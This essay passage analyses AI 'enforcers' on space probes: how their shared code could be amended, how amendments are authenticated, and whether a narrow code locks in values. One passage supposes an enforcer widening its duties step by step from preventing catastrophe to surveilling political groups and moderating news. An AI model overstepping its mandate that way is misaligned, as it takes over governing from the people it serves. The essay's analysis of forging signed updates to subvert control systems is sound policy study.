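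Some galaxies will become permanently unreachable because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the distance left to a far enough galaxy grows faster than a message can cover it. A message sent today can reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years. A galaxy now 10 billion light-years away will pass out of reach in about 9 billion years, and one now 1 billion light-years away in about 50 billion. Andromeda will stay within reach because gravity binds it to the Milky Way. An amendment has to cross the gap three times, so one proposed today could complete all three crossings only with galaxies now within about 5.5 billion light-years.

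### Living with two versions

Enforcers can't edit the shared code directly, because they compare their copies with a checksum from Earth and would treat any edit as damage. Each amendment should instead be a separate, numbered file attached to the unchanged original. An enforcer with amendments 1 to 12 can then tell that a neighbour with amendments 1 to 14 has a newer version rather than a corrupted one.

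Setting a start date late enough for every colony to hear of the change, year 300 in the example, would keep the old and new rules from conflicting. The colonies would need a common calendar, because under relativity two observers passing each other at 30 kilometres per second disagree by about four days about what is happening "now" 100 light-years away. Without a common start date, the nearest colony would switch in year 204 and the farthest in year 300, and for 96 years a ship could be legal at one port and illegal at the next. A common date would give the nearest colonists 96 years' notice of a ban, so they could do the forbidden thing before it took effect. Waiting would also be reckless if the ban covered an easy way to trigger vacuum decay.

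Amendments that only tighten the code don't need to take effect everywhere on the same date. Anyone who obeys the stricter version also obeys the older one, so each enforcer can apply a new ban the day it arrives, and colonies that haven't heard yet have a little more freedom for a while. But if only tightening is allowed, nobody can remove a mistaken ban. If one ban in twenty is a mistake, a code that has gained 100 bans contains about five bad ones. Companies could also use bans against their competitors, and a conspirator could disguise a loosening as a tightening. For example, "No enforcer may enter a private laboratory" is a prohibition, but it would keep enforcers from detecting violations there.

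If amendments could only remove rules, they couldn't turn the code into a tyranny. But they also couldn't address a newly discovered danger, and the restriction would favor anyone who wanted a ban lifted. A colony that drops a ban early can endanger colonies that still keep it, so a repeal should take effect everywhere on the same date.

Combining the two rules looks better than using either alone. A new ban could take effect wherever news of it arrives, then lapse after 600 years unless a full vote had confirmed it. Repeals would always wait until everybody had heard about them. Within 100 light-years, 600 years is enough for two complete votes.

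### What constitutions suggest about rigid rules

If the rules could never be amended, forged amendments would have no effect, and two versions could coexist only if expeditions had left with different rules. The opportunity for abuse would come before launch, when whoever wrote the rules could bind everyone after them.

National constitutions are the nearest thing to a test of how long rigid rules last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 of them between 1789 and 2006, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82. The constitutions lasted 17 years on average, and only 19% were likely to reach 50. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the Swedes replaced it in 1974. The American constitution has been in force since 1789, still less than the 300 years that one amendment would take among the colonies.

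Flexible constitutions were much more likely to last. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's procedures to estimate how easy it was to amend. Those one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton later credited the long life of Norway's constitution to the same flexibility, and counted only 14 constitutions out of 900 that had lasted 100 years.

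Researchers disagree about whether stricter amendment procedures lead to fewer amendments. In 2015 Ginsburg and Melton found that formal procedures had no significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions, and pointed to national habits instead. If they are right, it's hard to see how easy procedures could help a constitution survive. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objected that they had counted trivial amendments along with important ones and included dictatorships, where constitutions may not constrain anyone. Among 94 democracies, strict rules were associated with fewer significant amendments, while loose rules allowed such amendments but did not guarantee them.

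Even if flexibility does keep constitutions alive, a constitution can survive without succeeding. Elkins and colleagues blame ambitious leaders for the end of many constitutions. Getúlio Vargas, whom Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred from re-election, declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their term limits amended, so those constitutions survived by giving way. An enforcer would be useless if whoever was strongest could get its code changed in the same way.

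The comparison also fails on the most important point. People can replace a rigid constitution, and usually have, but they couldn't replace a rigid code backed by an enforcer that nobody could overpower. The 13% figure roughly measures how often people have wanted to escape a rigid constitution, so it gives no reason to expect a rigid code to fail.

### A fixed core, local judges and rules that expire

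Two-thirds of both houses of parliament can change most of Germany's 1949 constitution, but no majority can remove its basic commitments to human dignity, democracy and a federal state. Its drafters remembered 1933, when a two-thirds vote gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws that departed from the constitution of the time.

Somebody still has to decide what the unchangeable core covers. In 1970 Germany's constitutional court upheld an amendment that allowed secret wiretaps without letting the targets go to court, although three of the eight judges thought it violated the core. Germans can also replace the whole constitution, because its last article allows for a new one that the people freely adopt. Settlers could not replace an enforcer's core this way unless its builders had provided for it.

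If the core rules are fixed, colonies that haven't yet heard of an amendment differ from the others only over details. But whoever writes the definitions could weaken a core rule without changing its text. Suppose the core forbids any probe to leave without an enforcer, and an amendment defines a probe as a ship of at least one tonne. A one-kilogram ship that can rebuild a whole industry could then leave without an enforcer. To prevent this, enforcers would have to test every definition against the purpose of the rule. Deciding which rules belong in the core is a separate and harder problem.

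Local interpretation avoids the delay, since each colony's enforcer decides how old words apply to new cases. Elkins and colleagues found that giving a court the power of constitutional review was, along with easy amendment, among the strongest predictors that a constitution would last. But there may soon be as many versions of the rules as colonies, and they stay different until branches meet and reconcile their rulings. Colonists can also abuse this system without forging anything, because they supply the facts and arguments in every case and can push the meaning a little further each time. An enforcer could limit the damage by using its own readings only for matters that stay inside the colony, and the strictest reasonable reading for launches.

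Rules could also expire. The classic argument for this is the one that Jefferson made in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation can't bind the next. From a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law lapses then. To enforce it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". Jefferson didn't accept a power of repeal as a substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation so often block a repeal that the majority wants. (By coincidence, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions live longer than nineteen years.)

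Madison replied five months later in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that constant revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk a period with no government. If property laws lapsed, there would be violent struggles over who owned what. He added that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens, so people not yet born can fairly share a debt that paid for repelling a conquest. He also argued that people who don't object to an established law have tacitly agreed to it.

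Madison's point about conquest is a good defence of a rule against vacuum decay, since everyone born later benefits from the rule. The argument from tacit consent is much weaker in a colony with an enforcer. Colonists who know that nobody can overpower it may keep quiet because objecting is pointless, and in that case their silence is not evidence of whether they agree.

Jefferson's 19-year limit would be far too short. A renewal vote needs three trips, so it could include only colonies within about six light-years, in the two nearest star systems. Expiry does have the great advantage of taking effect even in galaxies that no message can reach, because the date is in the original code. Renewal creates the conflict between versions, because a colony that doesn't hear of it in time drops rules that its neighbours keep. Anyone who could jam the renewal message would benefit, and so would a minority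 large enough to block renewal and demand concessions. Both would gain less if only the details expired and the core rules remained.

### How does an enforcer know that an amendment is genuine?

Anyone with a transmitter could send a message and claim it came from Earth. The usual protection is a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. The builders would store Earth's public key in every enforcer.

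The signature proves only that somebody used the key. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing it in any century, the chance that it stays safe for 10,000 years is about 37%. It is safer to give separate keys to seven holders and require any five signatures. If the holders replace their keys every century, the chance that thieves get five in the same century falls to about one in 5 million over the same 10,000 years. But keys can also be destroyed. If each has a 1% chance of being destroyed per century, the chance of losing three in the same century is about one in 300 over 10,000 years, and after such a loss nobody could ever authorise an amendment again. Putting the holders around different stars protects them from a single government, but waiting for a holder ten light-years away adds 20 years to a decision.

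To replace a key, the holders sign the new public key with the old ones. An enforcer that has missed several replacements can follow the chain of signatures back to the keys it left with. A thief with enough old keys can also sign his own key as the replacement.

Suppose thieves on Earth send out a forged amendment, and the real holders notice five years later and send a warning. Both messages travel at the same speed, so the warning arrives five years after the forgery whether a colony is 100 or 50,000 light-years away. An enforcer that waits 50 years before obeying any amendment would therefore receive the warning in time. If the thieves transmit from a station ten light-years from Earth, Earth learns of the forgery after ten years, and its warning passes the station ten years after that. Colonies beyond the station are still safe, because the warning reaches them 20 years after the forgery.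 Emergency bans would also have to wait 50 years, unless they are temporary.

Thieves could send false warnings too. If a warning can only stop an amendment, a false one would at worst leave the old code in force. Colonists who control the antennas can't forge an amendment either, but they can hide one. The enforcer could detect this from a missing number if it expected a signed, numbered bulletin every year, even when nothing had changed.

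### How long can anyone trust a signature?

A signature scheme depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. No one has proved that any practical scheme will stay hard to break forever, and events in 2026 showed that confidence can change quickly.

Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could break the signatures that most of the internet has relied on. Most of the replacements chosen by the US standards agency NIST use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme that no live system used. According to The Hacker News (2026), an AI model found the attack in about 60 hours, and the attack cut the work of recovering a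 key for the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a 67-million-fold reduction. Attacking the larger versions is still impractical.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a broader result found by its AI, a quantum algorithm for lattices with a special repeating structure, which designers use to make keys smaller. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of the repeating block. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 makes such an attack about 2 million times slower, while an attack that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps becomes slower by a factor with 309 digits. Larger blocks therefore add far less protection than cryptographers had believed. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

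The attack doesn't threaten anyone's data today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed it the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice signature standard. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. ML-DSA also keeps its blocks at a fixed size of 256 and gains strength by adding more of them, so the speed-up for large blocks doesn't apply directly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who use the standards to do nothing for now, although some systems already sign software with ML-DSA. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards.

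CIRG expects the attack to improve, and nobody knows whether it will ever take little enough computation to matter. CIRG also considered it good news that Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the repeating structure, and that other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind those lattices.

A separate problem appeared two days later, when Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The government has not named the systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects claims that they include elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses for signatures, but nobody has confirmed this. NIST had published its plan for retiring the older algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum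 Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only in October, and Soghoian notes that it promised a faster timetable six weeks later.

An internet company can replace a weak signature scheme within months or years, but an enforcer 50,000 light-years away would keep accepting signatures made with it for 50,000 years after Earth had dropped it. This delay would matter less if researchers on Earth found the weakness, because the warning would leave along with the news, and the waiting period would protect the colony. The main danger is that somebody in the colony finds the same weakness independently, tells nobody and forges an order to the local enforcer. A signature scheme therefore has to withstand the best mathematician or AI in every colony.

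CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one of them quickly. Suppose each scheme has a 1% chance per century of being broken, an amendment needs valid signatures under three unrelated schemes, and replacing a broken scheme takes 300 years. Over a million years, about 300 schemes would fail. Each time, there would be about a 0.09% chance that the other two both failed before the replacement arrived, so the chance that someone could ever forge an amendment would be roughly one in four. With five schemes, it would be about one in 2,500. Those odds assume that the schemes fail independently, but a single advance in AI could weaken several in the same year, as events in 2026 showed for lattices.

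Enforcers can also use clumsier signatures than websites can, because amendments would be rare. In 1979 Leslie Lamport described a signature scheme that needs only a checksum that nobody can run backwards. To prepare for a 256-bit message, the signer picks 512 random numbers, two for each bit, and publishes the checksum of every one. The signer then signs the message by revealing one number from each pair, the first if that bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the revealed numbers against the published checksums, but a forger who wants to change even one bit needs a number that is still secret. Each set of numbers can sign only one message. Published checksums for 10,000 amendments would take up about 164 megabytes, a tiny fraction of an enforcer's 125 terabytes.

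Checksums have failed too. Engineers sign a long text by signing its checksum, so a drafter who can find two texts with the same checksum can get the harmless one signed and send the other with the same signature. Researchers found such pairs in 2004 for MD5, a checksum published in 1992, and in 2017 for SHA-1, published in 1995.

One kind of check would survive any advance in mathematics. Earth and a single enforcer share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, and Earth attaches to a message *m* the tag

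*t* = (*a* × *m* + *b*) mod *p*,

where *p* is a prime number and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. With *p* = 101, *a* = 17 and *b* = 40, the message 5 gets the tag 24. An impostor who sees both still has only one chance in 101 of guessing the right tag for a different message, however powerful his computers are. With a prime of 78 digits, he has practically none. But each pair of secrets works for only one message, and every enforcer needs its own. Anyone who can read an enforcer's memory can also forge its orders, which isn't true of a public key.

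### Safeguard or weakest entrance?

An attacker with valid signatures could make all the enforcers carry out his rules without overpowering them, hacking them or corrupting their replicas. Error correction would then preserve the forged rules. An update channel that can change anything is therefore the weakest point in the system, and a well-meant but faulty update could do as much harm as a forged one.

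Having no update channel is safer only if the code is right on the day of the first launch. Even if scientists know all the physical dangers by then, as Forethought expects, few people would trust the first version of the code to govern a galaxy. Most mistakes should be found early, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the code contains a serious mistake, that an undiscovered mistake has a 50% chance of being found each century, and that the channel has a 0.1% chance per century of being abused. The chance of finding a mistake is then 10% in the first century and 0.16% in the seventh, but it falls below the chance of abuse in the eighth, to 0.08%. If an abuse would be as bad as the mistake, the channel should close after seven centuries. If it would be ten times as bad, because it would take over every enforcer at once, the channel should close after four, which is barely long enough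 for one complete vote among colonies 100 light-years away.

These numbers are invented, but a channel for changing the rules probably makes the system safer if it is narrow and temporary. It should be able to add bans that expire unless a full vote confirms them, and to repeal them after a long wait. It should never be able to change the rule that every probe carries an enforcer, or widen its own powers. The closing date is the hardest part to defend, because some mistakes take much longer to recognize than others. Physicists may find most of theirs within a few centuries, but people took thousands of years to agree that slavery was wrong.

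## Can the rules stay narrow, or do they freeze a whole set of values?

The shared code would bind people who had no part in writing it, and after its last amendment it would stay fixed for as long as the enforcers lasted. Forethought admits that sending out enforcers is "a lock-in event", but argues that a code with only a few prohibitions locks in very little. Whether that is true depends on what counts as lock-in, and on how much moral judgement a short rule contains.

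### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord wrote that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires deciding whose ability to change things counts. For example, colonists might be able to repeal a rule by a simple vote but never do so because their ancestors designed them never to want to. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), considers cases like this central to what people mean by lock-in.

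Finnveden and colleagues define it by probability instead. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations. Value lock-in, in the global form that worries them most, has two conditions:

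1. Beforehand, powerful actors might end up with many different values.
2. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

They count a lock-in even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

Suppose the observer gives five possible codes a 20% chance each. If the first probes leave with one of them and its chance rises to 99%, the launch has locked in that code, even if there is a formal procedure for amending it. If the chances stay at 20% because amendments are easy, the launch has locked in the enforcers but not their code.

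Under this definition, doing nothing and letting the colonies go is also a lock-in event. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a future in which many independent groups send colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

The definition also leaves it unclear whether a narrow code is *value* lock-in, because that depends on who counts as powerful. The enforcer is the strongest power in its colony, and every enforcer has the same code, so on a literal reading value lock-in is complete as soon as the enforcers arrive, however short the code. If the colonists also count as powerful, because they run everything the code doesn't mention, then powerful actors can still hold almost any values. Forethought's defence works only on the second reading, so it depends on the colonists keeping real power.

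Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from a careful one. Ord's classification of permanent dystopias helps here. According to *What is lock in*, a survey by Formation Research, it covers worlds that nobody wants, worlds that a small group forces on the rest, and worlds that people want only because they are misguided. A code could produce any of these. Voting could free colonists from a code they dislike, but not from a bad one they have come to want.

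### Six codes, from least to most

The six codes in this table run from the least ambitious to the most:

| Code | Moral judgement it needs | Surveillance it needs | What later generations can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on galactic catastrophes | Little, since almost everyone wants the universe to survive | Near-perfect, but only of activities that could cause one | Certain experiments stay forbidden |
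| Protection of property | Who owns what at the start, and who inherits | Launches, borders and contracts | The first division of the stars, except by sale or gift |
| Limit on suffering | Which beings feel, and how much pain is too much | What every large computer is running | The builders' answers to those questions |
| Taxes for public goods | What is worth paying for, and who should pay | Output, fairly loosely | The duty to pay, and perhaps the purposes |
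| An AI that makes all major decisions | A complete view of what is good, or of how to find out | Almost everything | Who decides |
| One value imposed everywhere | A complete and final view | Almost none | Everything |

Forethought's plan combines the ban on catastrophes, the protection of property and the limit on suffering, with taxes as a "maybe", so it is about halfway down the table. A restraint regime, a code that forbids only a few acts that could harm other colonies or cause extreme suffering, would leave out property and taxes.

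A more morally ambitious rule doesn't always need more surveillance. A galactic tax needs much looser monitoring than a ban on vacuum decay, and filling space with hedonium would leave nobody to monitor. MacAskill similarly argues that a dictator who can design loyal subjects has no need to spy on them. A colony without surveillance therefore isn't necessarily free.

Even the shortest code in the table brings other rules with it, because the enforcer has to stay dominant. No colonist could freely build a mind more capable than the enforcer, or become one. Most people would accept this, but some want to go to space to become such minds, and the rule would forbid what they care about most.

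The boundary between keeping order and governing is also hard to hold. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the AI 2040 scenario, explains that the governments in that scenario eventually give trustworthy AI the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for people. Presidents still make the daily decisions, but if a coup leader orders a nuclear launch, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Stopping the launch seems neutral, but stopping the coup isn't, because it protects whoever is in office, and some governments deserve to fall. An enforcer would have to tell the two apart and leave the coup alone.

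### Forbidding torture

Almost nobody defends torture, so a ban on it looks like the easiest moral rule to agree on. Now suppose a company in the colony runs a simulated war with ten million simulated soldiers, who scream when they burn. The enforcer has to decide whether anybody is in pain, and today's theories of consciousness give different answers:

- Functionalists think that feeling depends on what a system does with information. If the simulation is detailed enough, the soldiers suffer.
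- Integrated information theory says that feeling depends on how the physical parts affect one another. Soldiers simulated on an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing, but the same minds running on chips wired like neurons might feel a great deal.
- Philosophers who tie feeling to biology think that a simulated burn hurts no more than a simulated storm makes anything wet.

The code could adopt one theory, but if that theory were wrong, every enforcer would apply the mistake. Wrongly choosing the biological view could permit torture on an unprecedented scale, while wrongly choosing functionalism would ban some harmless simulations. The second loss is much smaller, so the case for caution is strong.

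But caution is hard to limit. If the enforcer estimates a 10% chance that the soldiers feel pain, the war has a million expected victims, which seems enough to forbid it. At 1% or 0.1%, the same reasoning might cover characters in computer games, or the insects that a farmer kills to protect a crop. The company could also adjust the simulated pain to fall just below whatever threshold the builders picked.

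Besides deciding who can feel, the enforcer has to decide how much suffering is too much. AI 2040's supplement on space says that even very advanced AI might need some time to work out the exact limits of torture and slavery. It asks, for example, whether a terrible experience is acceptable if somebody needs it for a very good life overall. One reader asked why AI that could answer this wouldn't also solve the rest of moral philosophy, so that the delegates could ask it what the ideal civilisation looks like. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI probably could, and that people should use it that way, but that making AI so good at philosophy may be very difficult.

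This exchange is a problem for anyone who wants a narrow code. The ban on torture seems to need an AI that is wise about consciousness and value, and an AI that wise would be a candidate for making all the major decisions. Letting it set torture thresholds is less risky than letting it decide everything, because a mistake would do less damage. Still, although the ban forbids a narrow set of things, its definitions draw on most of ethics.

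The cause of the suffering matters too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (an s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale) distinguishes suffering that is inflicted intentionally, suffering that is a side effect of pursuing another goal, and suffering that happens without anybody acting. A rule against intentional harm would miss a laboratory that runs trillions of miserable simulated animals to test medicines. A rule that covered side effects would require the enforcer to inspect research and farming. If it also covered natural suffering, it might stop colonists from planting a forest and filling it with wild animals, since many wild animals starve or get eaten young.

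Builders could keep the rule narrow by forbidding only suffering on an enormous scale. Forethought writes of suffering "many orders of magnitude worse" than factory farming on Earth. Suppose the limit is a thousand times as bad as factory farming. People kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, so the limit would be equivalent to the suffering of about 80 trillion animals a year. Even if one tortured person counted for as much as a thousand of those animals, a colony could torture a billion people every year and reach only an eightieth of the limit. A rule this narrow would allow most historical atrocities, and a rule that banned them would need an enforcer involved in everyday life.

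### Enforcing property

An enforcer that protects property needs an initial list of owners. Perhaps 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or 2.5 for each person alive. If people divided them in the same proportions as today's wealth, about 38% would go to the richest 1% and about 2% to the poorer half. Each person in the richest 1% would get 95 galaxies, while each person in the poorer half would get a tenth of one, which is still about ten billion stars.

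The LessWrong critic of AI 2040's epilogue thinks this kind of inequality is unacceptable even when the poor are that rich. Luxuries lose their appeal as people accumulate them, but usable energy keeps minds running, so someone with 950 times the energy could live about 950 times as long. The scenario gives out claims widely and then lets people sell them, which the critic compares to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled most of the industry. The critic also worries that if people believe the shares will freeze when advanced AI arrives, they have every reason to grab what they can now and to resist any safety measure that delays their gains.

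It is reasonable to reply that a person with ten billion stars loses nothing they need because a neighbour has more, and that a settled division is better than a war over a fair one. AI 2040 also suggests reserving 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, and a waiting period before anyone can sell. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an earlier essay on Alexander's blog, says that even slight redistribution might let the poor live like kings, but admits that a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of space forever "may feel weird and bad". How bad it is probably depends more on what the owners do with the galaxies than on their comfort. If twenty people with little imagination own nearly everything, nearly all of it goes to waste.

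Others doubt that the question will come up. *On owning galaxies* calls it unimaginative to expect that people will soon trade shares in an AI company for galaxies, and argues that even a well-aligned AI needn't preserve today's arbitrary division of wealth. That may well be right about AI in general, but built-in enforcers programmed to protect property would have to preserve that division.

MacAskill's essay suggests that the enforcers might matter less than how star systems are first allocated. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets one can keep it forever without help. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever is strongest when settlement begins, and an auction would favour whoever is richest. A carefully reasoned procedure could be better, but people would be stuck with its mistakes. There might also be little time to choose, since MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough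 energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy.

One way to avoid freezing the first division is to leave most of space unowned for now. The critic suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first, then holding a new competition or civic process for each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first, so later generations would have far more to distribute than the founders did. The critic also suggests forbidding people from selling their shares at all. Both proposals would take more policing than a permanent first division, because enforcers would have to hold settlers back at each boundary until people had decided, perhaps for thousands of years, or look for disguised sales.

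Leaving property out of the code doesn't make an enforcer neutral either. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* noted that today's negotiations have war as a last resort, and asked what would replace it if an AI made war impossible. On Earth, the answer could be that everyone keeps what they have. Nobody has anything in space yet, so a peacekeeper would need a rule for what happens when two parties want the same star and can't agree.

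Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" gave the idea its name, argued that people own something justly if they acquired it fairly or received it freely from someone who did, and that a just system has to correct past thefts. He would therefore not have accepted today's holdings as a starting point without question. An enforcer that followed Nozick would need a way to judge how people came to own their property, as well as a register of who owns it now.

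### Is a narrow code the least that would work?

Forethought suggests that its plan may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, but it compares the plan only with more controlling alternatives. Testing the claim would require comparing the plan with less controlling ones.

- People could delay settlement. This keeps almost every option open, but somebody has to enforce the delay, and a delay that never ends also locks in a future.
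- Machines without colonists could gather materials and send them home, an idea that Jordan Stone has raised. There would be no distant societies to police. There would also be no distant societies, which gives up the diversity that Forethought wants to protect.
- Colonies could watch one another and raise the alarm. That might shorten an atrocity, if anyone could act on the alarm. It would not help against vacuum decay, which arrives almost without warning.
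- A simple protocol could check departing probes and do nothing else. It would prevent a wasteful race, but not an experiment in a laboratory.

If somebody could trigger vacuum decay, Forethought is probably right, because nothing milder would stop the experiment before it happens. The claim is weakest for property. If defence is strong, owners don't need the enforcer. If it is weak, a rule against attacking other systems would provide most of the protection without endorsing anyone's title to them. The case for a limit on suffering depends on how the harm it would prevent weighs against the number of moral questions it would close, and no calculation settles that.

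A code that starts out minimal may also not stay minimal. MacAskill warns that the world could commit itself to a few minimal moral norms that lead "inexorably" to much fuller lock-in. The essay calls the mechanism "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. After 17 rounds it has lasted 1.3 million years, though it never planned more than one step ahead.

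An enforcer could expand its duties in the same way. Suppose its code requires it to prevent catastrophes. Plots are easier to stop early, so it begins to watch political groups that might produce plotters. Angry people join such groups, so it begins to moderate news that might anger them. Each step follows from the rule and the previous step, so the code never has to be amended. To prevent this, the code would have to forbid some actions even when they would avert a catastrophe, which could mean letting one happen.

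### Hanson against MacAskill

People were already debating lock-in before anyone proposed built-in enforcers. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warned that whoever controls advanced AI could make their values permanent, since software doesn't age and can copy itself. He called for a long reflection, a period of safety in which people would work out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. He also described a "lock-in paradox" in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Built-in enforcers are a clear case of this paradox.

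In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson objected that MacAskill's book mixed up two processes: a takeover by an immortal power with stable values that suppresses every deviation, and competition among many groups that gradually makes the fittest values the most common. He doubts the takeover scenario. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values change all the time, and software, though immortal in principle, "consistently rots". He adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't be permanent.

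Hanson's main objection is that a central power strong enough to hold a long reflection and limit competition between nations could also freeze their values, a danger MacAskill doesn't consider. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He suspects that many people like regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose to others in open competition.

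The objection is stronger against enforcers than against anything in the book, because enforcers would be a central power in every colony at once. The argument from rotting software is weaker. Programs rot mostly because people keep changing them and the systems around them, and an enforcer's builders would try hard to prevent both. Hanson also accepts that competition may eventually lead to convergence, so the disagreement is about whether a future that central planners choose quickly is worse than one that arrives slowly without anyone choosing it. Anyone who thinks competition would produce something tolerable should side with Hanson, but someone who expects it to favour colonists who use up everything for speed has a reason to accept a central power and try to keep its code short.

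Since then, MacAskill has leaned further towards the view that the future will settle soon. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the possible value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. If that is right, people will choose some lasting rules whether they mean to or not, and refusing to write a code leaves the choice to whoever gets to space first.

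Avi Parrack, who long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, now suggests that people might "lock out" catastrophe and tyranny without locking in much else. The definitions of both words would be only loosely fixed, so later cultures could amend them. Only the enforcers would hold overwhelming force, but they would have few privileges, while everyone else would have great freedom. Most beings would probably live in virtual worlds, where they could do nearly anything without endangering the machines that everyone depends on.

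Permanently preventing tyranny is much more ambitious than preventing catastrophe, which a restraint regime already does. A colony where one family has ruled for a thousand years and the people seem content might be a tyranny, and so might one where a strict religion raises every child. The enforcer would have to judge each government, and colonists whose government failed the test would be ruled from outside after all. A milder rule might forbid only governments that prevent people from leaving, since an enforcer already has to watch launches.

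### What if our ancestors had written the code?

Critics often ask what would have happened if an earlier society had had enforcers. If its people had believed that regular human sacrifice kept the rain coming, and that stopping would doom everyone, they would have written the practice into the code in good faith, and we would still be sacrificing people today.

Defenders reply that this society made a mistake about rain, not about values. If its code had set the society's survival as the aim and let people change the method as they learned more, the sacrifices would have ended when people understood the weather. So a code should state aims and leave factual questions open. They add that refusing to fix any values now doesn't keep the future open, because a later generation, perhaps one that values sacrifice for its own sake, may lock in its values instead.

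This reply works well for vacuum decay but rather badly for suffering. MacAskill's essay cites the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which Pope Innocent III launched to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people. The crusaders' church taught that heresy led souls to endless torment. A thirteenth-century code that said only "prevent extreme suffering", with the facts left to the best experts of the day, would have required the enforcer to suppress heresy. That wording would have been as narrow as Forethought's and as sincerely meant. An enforcer that could update its beliefs might have stopped in time, but only if its builders hadn't fixed what counts as evidence about the soul.

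We don't know which of our certainties is like that. Theories of consciousness are a good candidate, because nobody can yet test them directly and the answer decides who counts morally. This is a reason to delay setting a permanent limit on suffering for as long as possible, and *AGI and Lock-in* describes how people could do so. They could first make society stable in a few basic ways, then reflect for hundreds of years and lock in their values gradually as they became more confident. This seems feasible on Earth. With enforcers, the reflection has to happen before the probes leave, or later conclusions will reach each colony only as fast as amendments can.

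### People born under the code

Settlers who board a probe may agree to its enforcer, but their descendants can't. If 1,000 settlers found a colony that keeps a population of 10 billion for a million years, and each person lives for a century, about 100 trillion people will live there, and only one in 100 billion of them will have consented.

Nozick faced a version of this problem in answering anarchists who asked what right any state has to rule people who never agreed to it. He argued that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People would hire protection agencies, and one agency would become dominant. It could then stop the remaining outsiders from enforcing justice in their own risky ways, as long as it compensated them with protection.

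An enforcer fits this argument imperfectly. The colonists didn't hire it, and under Forethought's plan it doesn't protect them from one another, since it leaves ordinary crime to local government. In return, it can hold every other colony to the same restraint. That is good compensation for a ban on vacuum decay, which protects everybody equally, but little compensation for a property rule if you are born in the poorer half.

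Nozick also hoped that a minimal state would allow many kinds of community, some of them very strict, because anyone who disliked one could leave. Colonists could leave one settlement for another, but not for a place without the code. They might not be able to leave at all if they had to pay for a starship. The code might therefore need to include a right to leave, and perhaps a fund to pay for the journey, which would bring back taxes.

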